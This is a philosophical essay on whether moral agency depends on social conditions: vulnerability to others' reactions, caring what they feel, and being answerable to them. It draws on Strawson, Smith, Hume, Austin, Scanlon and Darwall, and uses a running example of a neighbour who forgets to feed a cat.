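# Moral agency as a social matter: vulnerability, others' feelings, the demand for explanation, and whether machines qualify

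## What it means to say that moral agency is social

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, but babies and, on most accounts, animals are not. Many philosophers explain the difference by capacities that adults have and babies lack, such as reason or self-control. Others think this leaves out how moral agents live with one another. On their view, a moral agent can be hurt by other people's reactions, cares what those people feel about its conduct, and can be asked to explain itself. Philosophers disagree about whether these are conditions of moral agency or just familiar features of human life.

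### A forgotten cat

Ruth is going away for the weekend, and her neighbour Daniel promises to feed her cat. He feeds it on Friday evening, but then his brother turns up unannounced, and Daniel forgets about the cat until Ruth knocks on his door on Sunday night. The bowl is empty, the cat has eaten something out of the bin and been sick, and Ruth wants to know what happened.

In her complaint, Ruth tells Daniel what he failed to do and how she feels about it. He tells her that he forgot, explains about his brother, and apologises. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) held that a person who asks for forgiveness admits that others might properly resent the attitude behind the act, and disowns that attitude for the future. Daniel has to disown caring too little about Ruth and the cat that weekend to keep them in mind, though he bore them no ill will. He offers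 to pay the vet and to set an alarm next time. Ruth may accept this or ask for her key back.

Michael McKenna has built a theory of responsibility around exchanges like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes their stages. Someone does something that matters morally (the "moral contribution"). Someone else responds, for example with blame ("moral address"). The first person then replies, perhaps with an apology (the "moral account"), and the conversation can continue.

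The exchange works because Ruth's anger can hurt Daniel, he cares what she feels, and he owes her an answer. The anger can hurt him directly or through its consequences, since she may stop trusting him or tell the other neighbours. He cares about her feelings apart from those consequences, and would still mind if she had hidden her disappointment and he learned of it a year later.

A person can be hurt by someone without caring how that person feels. If Daniel were Ruth's tenant and stood to lose his deposit over the cat, she could hurt him even if he had no interest in her feelings. Whether Daniel can be hurt and whether he cares are questions about his psychology, but whether he owes Ruth an answer depends on what she is entitled to demand, and he would owe it even on a day when he felt nothing.

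### The terms

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Ruth and Daniel are both moral patients, and so is the cat, if one can wrong an animal and not only its owner. But the cat is not a moral agent. If it scratches Daniel, nobody asks it for an explanation. Being morally responsible for something differs from merely causing it. A jammed automatic feeder would have left the cat just as hungry, and Ruth might have kicked the feeder, but she would not have thought it had let her down.

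When Ruth asks what happened, Daniel could offer a justification or an excuse. If the vet had phoned on Saturday and told him not to feed the cat before an operation, he would have a justification. He would admit that he left the bowl empty but deny that this was wrong. If he had spent the weekend unconscious in hospital, he would have an excuse. It would still be bad that the cat went hungry, but he would not be fully responsible for it, or not responsible at all. The distinction comes from J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), which also notes that people accept a given excuse for small matters and reject it for grave ones. "I forgot" is a rather weak excuse. It rules out malice but not carelessness, and it would help Daniel more if he had forgotten to water a houseplant than it does when he forgot to feed a cat.

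An exempt person is not a proper target of blame at all. If Ruth had left her key with a four-year-old, she would have no complaint against the child, however solemn the promise. Strawson contrasted pleas such as "He didn't know" with pleas such as "He's only a child". If we accept that he didn't know, we see this particular injury differently but still regard him as a fully responsible agent, whereas if we accept that he's only a child, we see him differently. Gary Watson later called the two kinds of plea excuses and exemptions, the terms philosophers now use.

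Daniel is answerable to Ruth if she can rightly demand an answer from him. He is accountable to her if she may also blame him, penalise him or require him to put things right. The vet's phone call shows why both terms are useful. Ruth was entitled to ask about the empty bowl, so Daniel was answerable for it, but once he had told her about the operation there was nothing left to blame him for or to put right.

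Philosophers use these terms differently. Watson contrasts accountability with "attributability", which concerns whether an act reflects something morally important about the person, such as a virtue or a vice. Daniel's forgetting, for example, might count against him as a sign of thoughtlessness even if nobody was in a position to demand anything from him. David Shoemaker ties "answerability" more narrowly to a person's judgments about what is worth doing.

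### Agency as a capacity of the individual

On the main rival view, Daniel was already a moral agent when he took the key, and his conversation with Ruth does not help to make him one. His agency comes from abilities he would have even if no one's reaction mattered to him.

Immanuel Kant's version of this view, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), rests on the rational will, which is roughly the ability to act on principles that one could accept as laws for everyone. Daniel can work out for himself that promises would be worthless if everyone dropped them whenever something more interesting came up. Kant imagined a man whose own sorrows have extinguished his sympathy for other people, and who helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant thought this man's conduct showed moral worth more clearly than kindness that comes easily. Sympathy for other people is not quite the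 same as a stake in their opinion of oneself, but the example shows how little Kant thought moral agency depends on warm feeling. His moral agent does face a demand for reasons, but it comes from the agent's own reason.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential recent version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They start from a 1969 puzzle by Harry Frankfurt. Jones is considering some action. Black wants him to do it and can make him, but will step in only if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never acts. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, yet is responsible for what he did. Critics have asked how Black could know in advance what Jones would do unless determinism is true, in which case many of them would deny that Jones is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza agree with Frankfurt that he is,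 and conclude that responsibility requires what they call guidance control rather than the ability to do otherwise. An agent has guidance control when the action comes from a psychological mechanism that is the agent's own and is responsive to reasons. They require the mechanism, rather than Jones himself, to be responsive because, with Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had.

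Much then depends on how responsive the mechanism has to be. If it had to respond to every sufficient reason, hardly any wrongdoer would be responsible, since ordinary wrongdoers often ignore good reasons. If it only had to respond to some reason, people with bizarre patterns of choice would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would refuse to buy a basketball ticket at a thousand dollars but would buy it at two thousand. Fischer and Ravizza settle on "moderate" responsiveness. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, but it need only be capable of acting on some of them. They argue that if it would react to one incentive to do otherwise, it can react to any. This step has drawn considerable criticism.

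To apply the test to Daniel, we would ask questions such as whether he would have remembered if Ruth had told him that the cat was diabetic, and whether he would have gone round on Saturday if he had seen it crying at the window. If the answers form a sensible pattern, Daniel passes, whether or not Ruth's anger can hurt him.

The two pictures are closer than this makes them look. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of resentment, gratitude, praise and blame, so their account of an individual capacity includes a belief about other people's reactions. Fischer, in *Free Will Revolution Continued*, also separates the concept of moral responsibility from the conditions under which it applies, which leaves room for a combined view. One could agree with Strawson that a responsible person is an apt target for the reactive attitudes,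 his name for feelings such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, with which people respond to how they treat one another. One could then add that guidance control makes someone an apt target. But the combined view still doesn't require a responsible person to have any stake in those feelings, so Ruth's resentment might be apt even if Daniel is unmoved by it.

Moral agency can be social even when the agent is alone. If Daniel were shipwrecked on an island, he would still be a moral agent. A defender of the social picture can agree, because Daniel would still be the kind of person whom a reproach could hurt. Having a stake in others' feelings is a trait of an individual. So the disagreement is largely over which traits a moral agent must have, and whether we can describe them all without mentioning other people.

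### Constitutive, developmental and practical claims

Someone who says that moral agency is social could be making any of three claims, and the arguments for them are easy to confuse.

The constitutive claim is that nothing can be a moral agent without the social condition in question. If the condition is caring what others feel, then a Daniel who was incapable of caring would not be a moral agent at all, even a bad one. Watson finds an even stronger thought in Strawson, that the practice of making demands and resenting failures does not rest on first establishing that people are responsible. Instead, the idea of being responsible gets its sense from that practice. Fischer and Ravizza object that this seems to put every community's practices beyond criticism. If everyone on Ruth's street blamed left-handed people for sick cats, the view would seem to imply that left-handed people were responsible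 for them. R. Jay Wallace, who defends a view like Strawson's, replies that facts about responsibility do depend on practices of holding people responsible, but that a commitment to fairness is central to those practices. The neighbours could then appeal to fairness to criticise their own habit of blaming the left-handed.

According to the developmental claim, beings need the social condition to become or remain moral agents. Perhaps Daniel can keep a promise today because he broke one when he was six and saw how his mother reacted. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer have both defended practices of praise and blame partly on the grounds that they help people acquire and keep the abilities moral agency requires.

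The practical claim is that when someone like Ruth holds another person responsible, doing so has a point only if that other person meets the social condition. Watson supports a similar claim by treating blame as a form of communication, which has no point when the other person cannot understand it. But his condition is moral understanding. To extend it to caring, one would have to show that blame is also pointless when the other person fully understands it and is unmoved.

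Suppose psychologists proved that children learn to keep promises only if they mind their parents' disappointment. That would be strong evidence for the developmental claim, at least about how humans become moral agents, but it would not show that the adult Daniel has to go on minding, any more than a swimmer who learned with armbands has to go on wearing them. Susan Wolf's story of JoJo also illustrates the difference between how people develop and what moral agency requires of them. JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, was raised to be as cruel as his father and is content to be so. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. His upbringing matters to her argument only because it left him unable to appreciate that what he does is wrong. The argument would be just as strong if a blow to the head had done the same damage overnight. By the same reasoning, a being that acquired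 the right abilities without a childhood could be a moral agent, which matters for whether machines qualify.

Whether blame works is also a poor guide to who is a moral agent. Suppose Ruth knows from experience that when she complains to Daniel, he listens and agrees but does not change. She may decide not to bother. But he understood the promise he made and broke it, and his indifference seems more like a further fault than an excuse. Some philosophers also regard blame as a form of protest, which can be worth making even if the person blamed will not change. Conversely, shouting at a cat may keep it off the kitchen table, but this does not show that the cat did wrong.

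Writing in 1930, Moritz Schlick held that asking who is responsible is simply asking where reward and punishment need to be applied in order to work, so he would not have accepted this separation. The usual objection to such views is that they can imply that we should blame people known to be innocent if the effects would be good enough. This objection is serious, and it is one reason to keep the question of whether blame is useful separate from who deserves it.

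A person can also be responsible for something when it would be unfair for someone else to blame them for it. Smith, in *On Being Responsible and Holding Responsible*, criticises theories that make responsibility depend on whether such a reaction would be fair. Suppose Ruth let Daniel's tomatoes die last summer and never apologised. It would be unfair of her to lecture him about forgetting the cat, but he is no less responsible for forgetting it.

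The constitutive claim is the hardest of the three to support with observations. Even if every moral agent anyone has ever met had some stake in what other people feel, that would show only that the two go together in human beings, not that one is part of the other. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim, such as a Daniel who understands promises, keeps or breaks them for reasons, answers honestly when asked, and is not affected at all by other people's feelings. But defenders of the claim would deny that this Daniel is a moral agent, and they could do so while agreeing with their opponents about every fact of his psychology. They then need an argument that having a stake in others' feelings is part of what it takes to do wrong, and most of them look for it in what Strawson wrote about resentment.

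## Having a stake in what others feel

Strawson regretted that philosophers had stopped talking about "the moral sentiments". The phrase is associated with eighteenth-century Scotland, where David Hume and Adam Smith tried to explain morality by how people's feelings affect one another. They described in much more detail than Strawson did how one person's reactions come to matter to another.

### Hume on sympathy

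Hume used "sympathy" to mean the process by which one person comes to feel what another feels, rather than pity or concern, as we usually mean by it. In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he drew on this process to explain why people care so much about their reputations. He observed that people's pride in their virtue, beauty or wealth has little force unless others share their good opinion of themselves.

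Daniel cannot directly perceive Ruth's anger about the cat. He forms an idea of what she is feeling from her expression and tone of voice. The idea then grows more vivid until it becomes a feeling of his own, which happens most easily with people who resemble him or are close to him. Because Ruth is angry with him, he comes to share some of her low opinion of him, and this hurts. Hume, in *Treatise III*, compared this to a vibrating violin string setting off another string of the same tension. He thought sympathy was also the source of moral approval. We approve of generosity, for example, because we share the pleasure of those who benefit from it.

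But feelings can spread whether or not they are justified. Suppose Daniel had fed the cat every day, it was sick anyway, and Ruth was furious with him. He might feel just as bad, and would need some other way to tell that he had done nothing wrong. Hume had part of an answer. He knew that we sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and held that we correct for this by judging people's characters from a point of view we can all share. Adam Smith built his moral theory around a similar correction.

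### Smith's mirror and the impartial spectator

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), imagined a human being who grew up without contact with other people. Such a person would have joys and sorrows but attend only to the things that caused them. Smith thought he could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. Among other people, he would learn from their faces and behaviour which of his feelings they shared and which they disliked. He would then begin to have feelings about his own feelings, such as pride in his patience or shame at his temper.

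According to Smith, we start by criticising other people. We then discover that they criticise us just as freely, and we want to know whether they are right. To find out, we imagine watching our own behaviour from their point of view. Smith described this as dividing oneself into two people, one who acted and one who judges the act.

Smith thought that people have two separate desires, to receive praise and to deserve it. He pointed out that praise for something we did not do gives us little satisfaction, because it is really praise of someone else, and that we can take pleasure in having acted well even if nobody will ever know. He also claimed that murderers whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed because they could not bear knowing that they deserved to be hated. He argued that the desire for praise alone would only have made people want to seem fit for society, and that they needed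 the desire to deserve praise to make them anxious to actually be fit for it.

To decide what we deserve, we consult what Smith called the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows what we did and why, and who has no connection with anyone involved. Daniel would ask what such an observer would feel on learning about the promise, the brother and the cat. Smith compared this to a system of courts, in which real people ("the man without") judge our conduct first, and we can appeal their judgment to the imagined spectator ("the man within").

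Smith thinks a man who grew up alone would never learn to judge himself. But the adult he describes is more independent of other people than the image of the mirror suggests. He cares about deserving praise, which means caring about what others would feel if they were fair and knew the facts, even if they don't actually feel it, are dead, or never find out.

### Strawson on resentment

Strawson came to these feelings through a dispute about free will. Determinism is, roughly, the view that every event, including every human choice, follows inevitably from what came before. Some philosophers think that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they would still be useful ways of regulating behaviour. Others answer that blame is justified only if people deserve it, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agreed that usefulness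 was the wrong sort of basis, but he thought that ordinary human feelings could provide the right one without anyone having to disprove determinism.

Resentment and gratitude are responses to what Strawson called the quality of another person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference in what they do. Suppose a man treads on Ruth's hand. It may hurt just as much if he was trying to help her up as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent it only in the second case. Similarly, if a neighbour's new fence happens to keep the wind off her garden, Ruth benefits, but she has no reason to be grateful unless he had her in mind.

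Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), describes a reactive attitude as one person's reaction to what she takes to be the quality of a second person's will towards a third, though these need not be three different people. Ruth resents Daniel's lack of regard for her, and a neighbour who hears the story may be indignant on her behalf. When Daniel feels guilty, he is reacting to his own will towards Ruth. Frustration, such as Ruth might feel with the jammed feeder, need not concern anyone's will.

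This explains the difference between excuses and exemptions. An excuse shows that the person bore no ill will, as when Ruth learns that someone pushed the man who trod on her hand. With an exemption, we stop demanding goodwill from the person, and so stop resenting him. Strawson thought that we then take an "objective" attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. We may still pity him, fear him or even love him in some ways. We can also fight or negotiate with him, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. If Daniel had dementia, Ruth might quietly take back her key and feel sad, but she would not feel that he had let her down.

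We can also take this attitude for a while towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy, or because we are tired of being involved with them. Ruth could decide that reproaching Daniel is too exhausting and simply text him at eight every evening. Jonathan Bennett, who tried to tighten the theory, complained that Strawson never explained why the two attitudes should conflict. Ruth could send the texts and still resent having to. Strawson accepted that the attitudes can overlap. He noted that parents have to treat small children partly as people to train and partly as people who can already do wrong, and that they shift gradually from one to the other.

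### The argument about determinism

Strawson then asked whether determinism could give us a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes altogether. He argued that it would not excuse everyone, since it does not imply that people never know what they are doing or that they always mean well. Nor would it exempt everyone, because we exempt people for being abnormal or immature, and abnormality cannot be everyone's condition. He also thought that human beings were incapable of responding to a belief in determinism by taking the objective attitude to everyone all the time, because this would end personal relationships as we know them. If we did have the choice, he thought, we should make it by weighing what human life would gain and lose, which does not depend on whether determinism is true.

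The step about abnormality is easy to attack. If a fever left everyone on earth delirious, delirium would be normal, but it would still be wrong to blame people for what they did while delirious. Delirium exempts people because it takes away some ability, and it is logically possible for everyone to lack an ability. So a critic can argue that, if determinism is true, we all lack an ability that responsibility requires. Answering the critic requires saying which abilities matter and showing that people could have them even in a deterministic world, as Fischer and Ravizza try to do with guidance control.

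Readers also disagree about how the rest of the argument works. Hieronymi describes two common readings. In one, Strawson argues that we are psychologically incapable of giving up these attitudes. In the other, he argues that nobody can attack a whole practice by using ideas, such as desert, that get their meaning from it. She rejects both because Strawson twice accuses his opponents of a kind of contradiction, which neither reading would lead a reader to expect.

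The psychological reading would not justify blame in any case, since people may be unable to give up an unfair habit. Strawson compared the reactive attitudes with induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about the future from the past, which people also cannot help and cannot justify from outside. But induction does not make anyone suffer, so someone who thinks that blame and punishment hurt people who do not deserve it can reasonably ask for a better defence than that we cannot give them up.

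### From resentment to responsibility

For Strawson, to demand goodwill from people is to be prone to resentment and indignation when they fail to show it. To the extent that we see someone as outside the reach of these feelings, we don't see him as morally responsible. Strawson tentatively placed anyone wholly incapable of guilt or remorse in this group, which is one reason philosophers interested in his work so often discuss psychopathy. That tentative exclusion is as close as he comes to claiming that a moral agent must have a stake in what others feel.

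Readers disagree about how much of a theory of responsibility Strawson meant to offer. *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and the Problem of Blame* treats readings like Watson's, which put the practice of blame first, as a distortion. McGeer (2014) argues that Strawson was partly defending the practice by appeal to its consequences.

On either reading, the claim about guilt does not follow from what he wrote about resentment. Ruth resents Daniel's lack of regard for her, and Daniel could lack that regard without caring whether she resents it. A con man who seeks out lonely people and enjoys ruining them bears them ill will, and their resentment is fitting even if he finds it funny.

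A defender of the social picture can reply that the jammed feeder lacked regard for Ruth too, but resenting it would be silly because it could never have had any. A lack of regard is therefore an insult only from a being capable of regard. This seems right. The defender might add that having regard for Ruth includes caring what she thinks of how one treats her. This is much less obvious, since someone could show her regard by keeping promises to her and being careful not to harm her, even if he didn't care what she thought of him.

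Strawson claimed only that resentment, indignation and guilt are "humanly connected". He wrote that someone who fully had one of them without a trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint". But a saint who feels guilty about his own smallest failings and never resents anyone else's is surely a moral agent. If so, the connection between these feelings is a fact about people as they usually are, and there could be moral agents in whom the feelings are not connected.

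### Welfare and opinion

We can care about how other people are doing without caring what they think of us. Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher of the generation before Hume, traced these two concerns to separate senses. According to G. J. Mattey's commentary on Hume, Hutcheson's "public sense" makes us pleased at other people's happiness and uneasy at their misery, while the "sense of honour" accounts for our love of their praise.

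Imagine that Ruth is choosing between two neighbours to look after her cat for the weekend. One wants the cat to be well and Ruth to enjoy her weekend, but doesn't care what she thinks of him. The other very much wants her to think well of him, but would let the cat go hungry if he could blame the feeder. Ruth should give the key to the first. If morality needs only one of these concerns, it needs concern for other people's welfare.

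But the first neighbour is missing something too, because it would not occur to him that Ruth's anger might be justified. If he forgot the cat and she was angry, he would be sorry that she was upset, much as he would be if she had a headache. He would want to make her feel better, and he might bring chocolates instead of apologising if they worked as well. He would be treating her anger as a condition to relieve, which is rather like the objective attitude. To take her anger as a complaint, he has to care whether he has given her good reason for it. That concern is closer to Smith's desire to deserve praise than to either of Hutcheson's senses.

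Adam Smith gave a reason why people should usually care what others actually think. He held that the less sure we are of our own judgment, the more other people's judgments matter to us. Poets can never be sure that their work is good, so bad reviews torment them. The playwright Racine stopped writing for the stage after the poor reception of *Phèdre*. Mathematicians can prove their results, and the two greatest Smith had known seemed quite untroubled when the public ignored their work.

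People are biased when they judge their own conduct, and others' reactions can help correct them. Daniel is a poor judge of whether his brother's visit excused forgetting the cat, because he wants it to. Ruth's anger is evidence that it didn't. Her anger isn't conclusive, since she may be tired or unfair, but a person who gave it no weight would go wrong more often. This is a good argument that beings as biased as we are should care what others think of them, but it would not apply to a being that could judge its own conduct accurately without help.

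### Acting from principle

Kant's sorrowful man, who goes on helping people from duty after his sympathy has died, looks like a moral agent who acts well without feeling. Smith gives an example that seems to show the same thing. If an earthquake swallowed up the whole of China, a humane European with no connection to the place would express his sorrow, reflect on how uncertain life is, and then sleep soundly. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. But he would be horrified by the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith concluded that, because the man feels so little for them, "reason, principle, conscience" must hold him back, rather than benevolence.

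Smith's account, unlike Kant's kind of principle, still includes the thought of other people's reactions. The man's conscience reminds him that he is only one person among many, and that others would be right to resent him if he preferred himself so shamefully.

A Kantian can say that this thought is unnecessary. The man could recognise that a finger does not outweigh a hundred million lives, and act on that. Others would be right to resent him because the sacrifice would be wrong, so he can see that it would be wrong without first considering their resentment. This is a strong reply, and the earthquake example does not rule it out.

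Strawson offers a different defence that requires less feeling. He emphasises the offender's readiness to accept blame or punishment as his due, and does not think that people who accept blame always have "remorseful pangs". Daniel would show this readiness if he calmly said, "You're right, I let you down, and I'll pay the vet." But Kant's man could say the same. A condition this weak excludes only someone who can see that a complaint against him is justified and is not moved by it at all.

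### Defying what others feel

People who care what others feel are likely to go along with them, and sometimes almost everyone is wrong. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, a paper on blame and robots, mention Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. If moral agency depended on sensitivity to her neighbours' disapproval, her courage would seem to count against her being a moral agent.

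Smith's answer is that Parks could appeal from the man without to the man within. But his main example of someone facing false blame is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom the authorities in Toulouse executed in 1762 for murdering his son. Calas seemed to mind the disgrace more than the torture. The people who condemned him were mistaken about what had happened and would presumably have felt differently if they had known the truth, whereas Parks's critics knew exactly what she had done. She needed a spectator who was impartial as well as informed, and someone who grew up in a segregated town might easily imagine one with the town's prejudices. Smith also admitted that the man within loses confidence when everyone else is against us.

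Huckleberry Finn, whom Stedtler and Leventi also discuss, is in a worse position because his own conscience is mistaken. In Mark Twain's novel, he helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it. At one point he sets off to turn Jim in, but he can't go through with it after Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had.

Huck defies his society, but he still cares what other people feel, and Jim's gratitude stops him from turning Jim in. Many reformers also care a great deal about the feelings of people whom everyone else ignores. So having a stake in others' feelings need not make anyone a conformist. But it is not a reliable moral guide, because the same tenderness might have led Huck to send Jim back if he had been fond of a slave catcher.

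### Feelings that follow power

Many of the people who were angry with Parks were probably sincere. This is a problem for Strawson, who thought we hold one another to moral demands through resentment. Stedtler and Leventi report the philosopher Kate Manne's argument that reactive attitudes often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in their place. For instance, customers may resent a waitress who stops smiling at them when they would not resent a waiter for the same thing. Smith noticed something similar about class, and called the tendency to admire the rich and despise the poor "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments".

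Robots provide some evidence for this, because they can behave the same way while appearing male or female. In one experiment that Stedtler and Leventi cite, men liked male robots but not female ones when the robots refused morally questionable commands. Disliking a robot is very different from resenting a person, so the result is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if Manne is right.

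Power also affects whose resentment gets an answer. Stedtler and Leventi object that Strawson's picture suits people who can expect an apology when someone treads on their foot. If nobody apologises, the victim learns that others may treat her with disrespect. Prejudice can also work through exemptions. A manager who puts a woman's complaint down to hysteria has taken the objective attitude to her, and he no longer feels he has to reply to it.

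Strawson called the reactive attitudes "a prime realm of self-deception", accepted that they vary between cultures, and thought there was endless room to criticise them from within. One way is to check whether the supposed ill will was real. A manager may resent an employee's question about overtime as disrespectful when the employee only wanted to be paid.

That reply deals with many cases, but it does not help if the manager believes that his staff owe him deference. He may be right that the employee showed him none. To criticise him, we have to say that he was never entitled to it. We cannot establish that by examining his resentment or hers, so resentment cannot be the final test of who has done wrong. Wallace's appeal to fairness is one way to settle what the manager was entitled to, and Stephen Darwall's own theory centres on who may demand what from whom.

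Having a stake in others' feelings can harm a moral agent, though none of this shows that she could do without one altogether. If the waitress cannot bear her customers' displeasure, she will go on smiling at men who insult her. She would be no worse a moral agent if she learned not to mind their displeasure.

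## Being asked to explain oneself

Even if Daniel learned not to mind Ruth's displeasure, she could still ask him why her cat went hungry, and he would still owe her an answer. Some philosophers think being answerable to others matters more to moral agency than any feeling does. They disagree about who is entitled to an answer, and about whether a being could do wrong if nobody could question it.

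### What excuses reveal about action

Austin complained that philosophers talk about "doing an action" as if its meaning were obvious, and so treat winning a war as the same sort of thing as sneezing. He suggested looking at excuses instead. People who make an excuse say where their action went wrong, so the variety of excuses is a guide to the parts of an action.

Suppose two neighbours keep donkeys in the same field, and one of them decides to shoot his own. He fires, and then discovers that the dead donkey is his neighbour's. He shot it by mistake, because he was wrong about which donkey he was aiming at. If he had correctly aimed at his own, but the animals had moved as he fired and he had hit his neighbour's, he would have shot it by accident. People often use the two words interchangeably, but Austin thought that anyone who imagined both cases would see the difference.

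Austin divided action into stages, including finding out the facts, appreciating what they amount to, planning, deciding and carrying out the decision. Clumsiness and inattention are failures in carrying out the decision, while thoughtlessness, he suggested, is more often a failure to appreciate the situation. Daniel knew that the cat needed feeding and that he had promised to feed it, but when his brother turned up, it didn't occur to him that he would have to do anything about it on Saturday. If he had instead misread the date of Ruth's return, he would have had the facts wrong.

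Most excuses replace a serious charge with a lesser one. Austin wrote that the average excuse gets us "only out of the fire into the frying pan", and that someone who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness.

Austin also discussed a real case from 1874. Finney, an asylum attendant, was bathing a patient called Thomas Watkins and asked him to get out so that he could run a clean bath. A new attendant then distracted Finney with a question, and he turned on the hot tap by mistake and scalded Watkins to death. At Finney's trial for manslaughter, the judge said it would have been gross negligence to turn on the tap knowing that Watkins was still in the bath. But Finney said he had thought Watkins was out, and the jury acquitted him. Austin admired how carefully Finney distinguished what he had intended from what he had got wrong, and thought the judge had confused inadvertence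 with accident. He also pointed out that Finney turned on the hot tap by mistake, but did not scald Watkins by mistake. To assess an excuse, we have to know which description of the act it is supposed to excuse.

Austin says less about which excuses we should accept. *J L Austin on excuses* criticises him for leaving the moral implications of his analysis unstated, and gives the example of a man who digs a trench across a road to water his geraniums. If the trench causes an accident, the man can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't intend it, or even that he never imagined it could happen, because he should have imagined it.

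In *The Mark of Responsibility*, John Gardner argues that rational beings make excuses partly because they want what they did to make sense, and not only to avoid punishment. They would rather have a justification than an excuse, and would rather have an excuse than hear that there is no point in asking them to explain. This seems true to life. If Ruth's husband said, "Don't bother asking Daniel, he's hopeless", Daniel might be relieved, but he would also have reason to feel insulted.

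None of this shows that moral agents have to be asked to explain themselves. A hermit can shoot the wrong donkey by mistake even if he never has to explain it to anyone. When we make an excuse, we report facts about the action that were already true before anyone asked. To show that answering to others is part of moral agency, we need a closer connection between wrongdoing and what we can justify to other people.

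### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He has in mind people who are looking for principles that everyone can live by, who know the relevant facts, and who are not forced to agree.

In Daniel's case, we can start the test with a principle that lets people drop a promise whenever a visitor turns up. Ruth could object that she could then never go away for the weekend. Daniel could object to a stricter principle because it would have meant leaving his brother alone for ten minutes. Ruth's objection is much stronger, so she can reasonably reject the lax principle, but Daniel cannot reasonably reject the stricter one.

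Scanlon compares the objections of individuals instead of adding them together. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match that a huge number of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his. Critics reply that numbers must matter sometimes, for instance when we can save either one person or five from the same injury. Scanlon tried to account for this without adding up benefits, but philosophers still dispute whether he succeeded.

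On this view, the demand for justification is part of what wrongness is. Someone who acts wrongly has done something he could not justify to others on grounds they would have to accept if they were reasonable. The test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, so Daniel can apply it alone, and what he did is wrong even if Ruth never finds out, or is so fond of him that she would accept any explanation. The test therefore supports a modest condition on moral agents, that they can consider what others could say against their conduct, whether or not anyone says it.

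Some critics think the test of reasonable rejection is redundant. Leaving the cat hungry was wrong because of what it did to the cat and because Daniel had promised, and these facts already explain why Ruth could reject a principle that allowed it. Scanlon can answer that Daniel also had a reason to stay with his brother, and that the test explains how such competing reasons combine to make an act wrong. He also thought the test explains why we care about wrongness, since we want to live with other people on terms we could justify to them. But someone might avoid cruelty only because it hurts its victims, and he hardly seems less of a moral agent for it.

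### The authority to demand

Stephen Darwall said in *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, that his ideas most naturally support a theory like Scanlon's. His concern, though, is what happens when one person makes a demand on another.

Suppose a stranger is standing on your foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. One is to get him to see that you are in pain and to want it to stop. A grimace might be enough, without any words. Anyone who could relieve your pain would have the same reason to do so, and it applies to him because he happens to be well placed to help.

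You could instead demand that he get off your foot. You would be claiming the authority to require it of him, either because it is your foot or because you belong to a moral community whose members require this of one another. If he accepts your demand as valid, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays there. Darwall calls the reason you give him "second-personal" because it depends on a relationship in which one person can address a claim to another.

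Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains what Darwall calls second-personal competence as the ability to respond to a demand as a reason. The person addressed must be able to recognise the demand's force and impose it on himself. Someone who obeys only because he is afraid you will hit him has not done this, and neither has a dog that has learned to move when someone shouts.

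Authority distinguishes demands from threats. An armed robber can get people to hand over their wallets, but he has no authority over them, so they owe him no explanation if they hide their money in their shoes. Darwall makes the same point about law, which claims a right to obedience as well as the power to punish.

He then argues that the idea of moral obligation, unlike that of a logical requirement, includes the idea of someone to whom we must answer. We ought not to hold contradictory beliefs, but a stranger on a train normally has no standing to demand that we give one up. By contrast, if we have a moral obligation to keep off other people's feet, they can hold us to it.

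Darwall imagines a man who never steps on anyone's foot. The man treats the rule against it as more important than anything else he might want to do, but he denies that anyone, even God, has the authority to demand that he follow it. He respects the rule but not the people it protects, and Darwall thinks he cannot consistently believe that he has a moral obligation to avoid people's feet or that they have a right not to be stepped on.

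Darwall seems right that the man has missed something. If he trod on Ruth's foot and she complained, he might agree that he had broken an important rule and still not see what it had to do with her. But he is answerable to her despite this mistake, because Ruth can demand an apology whether or not he thinks she can. So if he is a moral agent, a moral agent need not accept that he answers to anybody, though Darwall's argument does require that he be capable of accepting it.

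### Claims that others can challenge

Answering a demand for explanation usually means making claims, and Robert Brandom has argued that making any claim exposes a speaker to questions. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he follows Wilfrid Sellars in calling this practice "the game of giving and asking for reasons".

When Daniel tells Ruth, "I fed the cat on Friday", he commits himself to the truth of that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that he was in her house on Friday. He also invites Ruth to rely on it and repeat it to the vet, and he takes responsibility for backing it up if someone gives a good reason to doubt it. If Ruth finds Friday's tin unopened, Daniel may point to the empty packet he used instead, or refer her to his brother, who saw him feed the cat. If he can do neither, he is still committed to the claim but no longer entitled to it, and Ruth should stop relying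 on it.

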